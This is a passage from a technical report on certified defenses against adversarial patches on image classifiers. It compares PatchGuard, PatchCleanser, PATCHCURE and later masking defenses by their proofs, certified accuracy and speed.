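A stronger attack could overturn any of the results in the previous section. Certified defenses avoid this problem by proving that no patch up to a given size can change the network's prediction on a particular image. The main ones mask parts of the image or of a feature map. PATCHCURE applied the same masking procedure at several depths of one network. Masking the image gave the highest accuracy, while masking the last feature map was 10 to 80 times as fast, depending on mask shape.

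### What a certificate proves

Let x be a clean image with the correct label y. Let A(x) be the set of all images that an attacker can make from x by changing the pixels inside one square of, say, 32 × 32 pixels. A defended network D has a certificate for x if

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

The set A(x) contains the images produced by every possible patch in every possible position, so a certificate covers any attack that respects the limit on the patch, no matter how the attacker found the patch. This includes adaptive attacks by someone who knows the defense, has all the weights and can run BPDA for as long as they like.

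There are too many possible attacks to test one by one. On a 224 × 224 image, the patch has 37,249 possible positions and can take 256³⁰⁷² forms in each. The defense therefore needs a structure that lets a short calculation replace the search.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with a certificate. At 61.6%, no attacker within the limit can push accuracy on the test set below 61.6%. The true accuracy under attack may be higher, because attackers may be unable to exploit some of the images without a certificate. The calculation also requires the correct label, so a defender cannot certify new pictures from a deployed camera. The test result only estimates how often the defense will hold on such pictures.

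### PatchGuard masks the last feature map

PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet-17, where a 32 × 32 patch can change at most a block of 6 × 6 cells in the last map. The other 640 cells keep exactly the values they have for the clean image. To stop a few huge values in the corrupted block from outweighing them, *PatchGuard* uses "robust masking". For each class, the defense does the following:

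1. Calculate how much evidence each cell gives for the class, and replace negative values with zero.
2. Find the 6 × 6 block with the most evidence for the class and set it to zero.
3. Add up the evidence in the remaining cells.

The class with the largest sum wins. As an example, take a row of five cells in which the patch can corrupt only one, so that the mask is also one cell wide:

Right class: 3 4 3 4 3

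Wrong class: 1 1 2 1 1

If the attacker raises the first cell of the wrong class to 100, an ordinary sum would give 105, but the mask removes the 100 and leaves 5. A more careful attacker might raise the cell only to 1.9, so that the mask removes the cell holding 2 instead. The sum is then 4.9. The wrong class's sum can never exceed 5, the total evidence in the four cells the patch does not touch, because the mask removes either the corrupted cell or one with at least as much evidence.

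The attacker can also weaken the right class. The first step prevents a corrupted cell from falling below zero, and the mask then removes one more cell, so in the worst case the right class keeps 17 − 4 − 4 = 9. Since 9 is more than 5, the image is certified. In a real map, the defender repeats this comparison for every position of the corrupted block and every wrong class, using a single pass through the network.

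Clipping can give a guarantee without a mask. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defense, squeezes the evidence in each cell into the range from −1 to 1. An attacker who corrupts 36 cells can then shift the difference between two classes by at most 72, so the image is safe if the right class leads by more than 72 in the other cells. The feature norm clipping of Yu and colleagues has no such guarantee, because its limit depends on an average that the patch can raise.

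Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images and Clipped BagNet 7.1%. Part of the gap comes from training, since only PatchGuard's network was trained with the certification procedure in mind.

Most of PatchGuard's loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive field rather than the mask. An undefended ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1%, an undefended BagNet-17 has 56.5%, and PatchGuard has 54.6%. On the ten easy classes of ImageNette, widening the receptive field raised clean accuracy, but certified accuracy peaked at 17 pixels. BagNets with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels had clean accuracies of 91.8%, 95.0% and 96.3%, and certified accuracies of 82.8%, 86.7% and 86.0%. With a wider receptive field, each cell of the feature map covers more of the object, but the patch also corrupts more cells.

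### PatchCleanser masks the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the mask from the feature maps to the input pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch removes it before it can affect any features, so the classifier can be any network, with receptive fields of any size. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defense tries a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If neighboring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

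The procedure, called double masking, has two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If all of these two-mask answers agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes the second round, return the most common answer from the first.

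One of the paper's illustrations of a mask set uses an image that is a row of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, a patch two pixels wide, and five masks that hide pixels 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. If the image shows a stop sign and the attacker changes pixels 2 and 3, only the mask on 2–3 hides the whole patch.

| First mask | Answer in the first round | Answers with a second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
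| 0–1 | yield | not needed | – |
| 1–2 | speed limit | "stop" when the second mask hides 2–3 | discarded |
| 2–3 | stop | all "stop" | returned |
| 3–4 | yield | not needed | – |
| 4–5 | yield | not needed | – |

The most common answer is "yield", which is wrong. The mask on 1–2 also gives a wrong answer, but it fails the second round because one of the second masks removes the patch and changes the answer to "stop". The mask on 2–3 has already removed the patch, so a second mask doesn't change its answer.

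#### Why the certificate holds

The defender certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. This test can be run without a patch, because an attacked image with the patch hidden is identical to the clean image under the same masks.

If the image passes, the defense cannot return a wrong label at any of the three steps. In the first round, at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right label, so the answers cannot all be wrong. In the second round, no mask can pass with a wrong label, because adding the mask that hides the patch gives the right label. If the most common answer is wrong, the mask that hides the patch goes to the second round and passes, so the defense reaches the third step only if the most common answer is right.

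#### Fewer masks have to be larger

The same six-pixel image needs only three masks if each is three pixels wide, but two of them can hide the entire picture. On real images, using fewer masks also means that each must hide more of the picture. The standard setting uses a 6 × 6 grid of 36 masks. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, the formula gives masks of 64 × 64 pixels, each hiding 8% of the picture. A 2 × 2 grid needs only four masks, but each must be 128 × 128 pixels and hides a third of the picture.

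Using a vision transformer and 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.2% of a sample of 5,000 images, taking 672 milliseconds per image. Their fastest setting took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%, because the network usually recognizes an object behind one mask. Certification is harder because the network must recognize the object behind every pair of masks.

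On the whole ImageNet test, the version with 36 masks achieved 83.9% clean accuracy, less than a percentage point below the undefended transformer, and 62.1% certified accuracy. PatchGuard achieved 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. This comparison does not isolate the effect of depth because the two defenses also differ in their network, training data and masking rule.

### PATCHCURE places the masks at any layer

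In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues made the depth of the masking adjustable. They split a network after layer k and restrict the receptive fields of the layers before the split, so that the patch can corrupt only part of the feature map at the split. The defense runs those layers once and applies double masking to the resulting features. The layers after the split have unrestricted receptive fields, but they must run again for every mask. The masks are applied to the image when k = 0, as in PatchCleanser, and to the final features when k = L, the total number of layers, as in PatchGuard.

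The proof for the image also applies to the features. The formula for corrupted cells gives the required mask size, and once a mask covers all the corrupted features, the rest are the same as for the clean image.

The main network is ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 attention layers. Before the split, attention stays within fixed groups of tokens. The table shows ImageNet results for groups of two full columns, with a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The undefended ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 83.7% and processes 191.7 images per second.

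| Layers before the masks (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

Moving the masks from the image to the final features made the defense almost ten times as fast but lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points and certified accuracy by 3.6 points. Most of the loss occurs when the masks are moved into the second half of the network. Masking after layer 6 was 75% faster than masking the image and lowered each accuracy by less than half a point.

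This is the fairest comparison of depths among the patch defenses in this report, because every row uses the same architecture, masking procedure and threat, and each network was trained with random masks at its own splitting layer.

#### The shape of the masks matters too

The groups can also be single columns or squares of 2 × 2 tokens. The next table compares the two extremes of depth for all three shapes.

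| Groups | Masks at | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | k = 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Two columns | k = 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| One column | k = 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| One column | k = 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| 2 × 2 squares | k = 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| 2 × 2 squares | k = 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |

At k = 0, no attention layer comes before the masks, so the groups can only determine the masks' shape. If each mask consists of whole groups, a 32 × 32 patch requires 6 masks that each hide 29% of the tokens with two-column groups, 12 that each hide 21% with one-column groups, and 36 that each hide 8% with square groups. The speeds roughly fit these numbers. The rise in certified accuracy from 47.8% to 61.6% therefore probably comes from smaller masks, not depth.

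The fastest version in the table and the most accurate one are 17.4 points apart, but only part of that gap is due to depth. Depth accounts for 3.6 points with column masks and 14.8 with square masks, because twelve layers of attention within tiny squares weaken the network far more than twelve layers within columns.

#### Why masking the image is slow

Each mask on the image requires a full pass through the network. If there are N masks after layer k of a 12-layer network, the first round of double masking runs

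k + N(12 − k)

layers. For six masks, this is 72 layers at k = 0, 42 at k = 6 and 12 at k = 12, where the only work left to repeat is averaging the features and one small classification layer. The second round adds more passes whenever the masks disagree, which also happens on clean images. With 36 square masks on the image, the defense needed about 62 times as many operations as the undefended network.

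#### Why masking late features costs accuracy

Masking lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount whether it is applied to the image or to the final features. Masking the image lowers ViT-B's clean accuracy from 83.7% to between 82.2% and 82.5%. When attention stays within groups in all 12 layers, clean accuracy before any masking is 79.4% for two columns, 77.4% for one column and 72.7% for squares. Masking the final features then lowers it by another 1.1 to 1.4 points.

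The additional loss at k = 12 therefore comes almost entirely from the restriction that keeps the patch from spreading. A dog's head and tail may lie in different groups, and the network can combine them only after the split. At k = 6 it has six full attention layers left to do this, but at k = 12 it can only average.

A larger network can recover some of the loss. Masking the final features of ViT-Large, which has 24 layers, gave a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 47.7% at 58.0 images per second. ViT-B with masks after layer 9 was about as fast and slightly less accurate on both measures, but used less than half the memory.

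#### Two masking rules at the same depth

Xiang and colleagues also ran PatchGuard's robust masking on the final features of the same transformers. With two-column groups, it certified 23.1% of images, while double masking certified 44.2% and ran at almost the same speed. With squares, the figures were 33.0% and 46.8%. Much of PatchGuard's disadvantage against PatchCleanser therefore comes from its masking rule rather than from working on features.

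The five-cell example suggests why. Robust masking compares the right class after losing two cells with the wrong class after losing only one. Double masking masks the same two regions for both classes, so its test is easier to pass.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy also appears with a weaker guarantee. Minority Reports, another masking defense, raises an alarm when the masked predictions disagree, and it guarantees only that an attack leads to the right label or an alarm. It certified 74.3% of images at 2.5 images per second with masks on the pixels, and 64.7% at 196.8 images per second with masks on the final features of the two-column network. An attacker can still disable such a system by making it raise alarms constantly.

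### Certified defenses from 2025 and 2026

Double masking can certify very few traffic-sign images unless the network was trained with masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With the defense, a normally trained ResNet-50 classified 96.1% of the clean images correctly, but only 4.8% had a certificate. The masks in the middle of the grid caused the failure because they can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80. In a smaller network, one such mask raised the error rate from about 3% to more than 50%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs had a certificate.

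They then trained the network on images under random pairs of the defense's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defense fell to 93.7%. The defense procedure is unchanged, so it runs as fast as before.

The baseline was weaker than PatchCleanser's usual setup because its networks were trained without Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. Cutout alone would probably have produced some of the 55-point gain. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once and used 2,000 test images. But the gain is large enough to show that training with masks matters a great deal for signs. PATCHCURE's networks were already trained with masks at every depth, so this result gives no reason to prefer one depth over another.

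In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round of masking. Their masks overlap so that every possible patch lies inside a fixed number of them, for example two. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly two votes, the defense returns that class. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas in double masking it grows with the square of the number of masks in the worst case. They report certified accuracies up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

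The voting rule, as Lyu and colleagues describe it, seems to leave a gap in the guarantee. Suppose there are ten masks, and the two that hide the patch give "stop". The attacker can influence the other eight predictions. If one of them is also "stop", two are "yield" and five are "speed limit", then "yield" is the only class with exactly two votes, and the defense returns it. Such a patch may be very hard to make, but a certificate has to rule it out. PatchCleanser's second round does this by exposing any wrong answer that depends on the patch. Lyu and colleagues state that their coverage condition is sufficient for certification, but coverage only ensures that some votes are correct, and the rule may still return a different class. If this objection can be answered and the guarantee holds, the reported gain would change the trade-off for image masking.

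*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. It also masks the image and requires the same choice between fewer, larger masks and more passes.

A defense without a certificate can still do better in a test than a certified one. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's internal activations to find the most influential parts of the image and blurs those pixels. Unlike PatchCleanser, the method does not require the patch size in advance. With patches covering 2% of ImageNette pictures, it restored the right label on 96.0% of the successfully attacked images, compared with 91.2% for PatchCleanser. However, Mehrotra and colleagues had reduced PatchCleanser's mask setting from 6 to 3, which makes each mask larger. With the full set of 36 masks, PatchCleanser's own tests certified 94.4% of all ImageNette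 images for a ResNet, against every patch of that size. Mehrotra and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack and acknowledge that a patch designed to manipulate the activations might evade their defense.

### Patches and filters outside the guarantee

The defender has to choose the maximum patch size in advance, and the guarantee does not cover larger patches. Preparing for larger patches requires larger masks. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image to 46.1% for one covering 8% and 20.5% for one covering 25%. Among the PATCHCURE versions, the one that masked the final features with two-column groups was the most sensitive to patch size.

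The shape and number of patches also affect how many images can be certified. In a test on 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of them against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, since a long thin strip needs different masks. It certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. To cover two patches, the first round must use pairs of masks, and the model must label the image correctly under every combination of up to four masks. A set of 36 masks produces 66,711 such masked images.

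PATCHCURE with square groups and masks on the final features certified 34.9% of images against two 32 × 32 patches, down from 46.8% against one, and still processed 164.6 images per second. Feature masks therefore have a larger speed advantage when there are several patches.

A one-patch certificate covers the stickers from the RP2 attack only if a single permitted square can contain all of them. A real sticker may also cast a shadow on the sign around it, changing pixels that must be clean for the proof to hold. Masking can remove a norm-bounded perturbation only by hiding the whole image.

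These results are for masks and don't show where a blur should go. The proofs require the mask to delete every trace of the patch, so that the remaining data is the same with or without the attack. A blur instead mixes the patch into its surroundings. After a 5 × 5 blur, a 32 × 32 patch affects 36 × 36 pixels, each of which still contains some of the attacker's values. A blur also doesn't require small receptive fields, which caused nearly all of the additional accuracy loss when PATCHCURE masked late features, so that loss is a poor estimate of how much accuracy would be lost by moving a blur deeper into a network.
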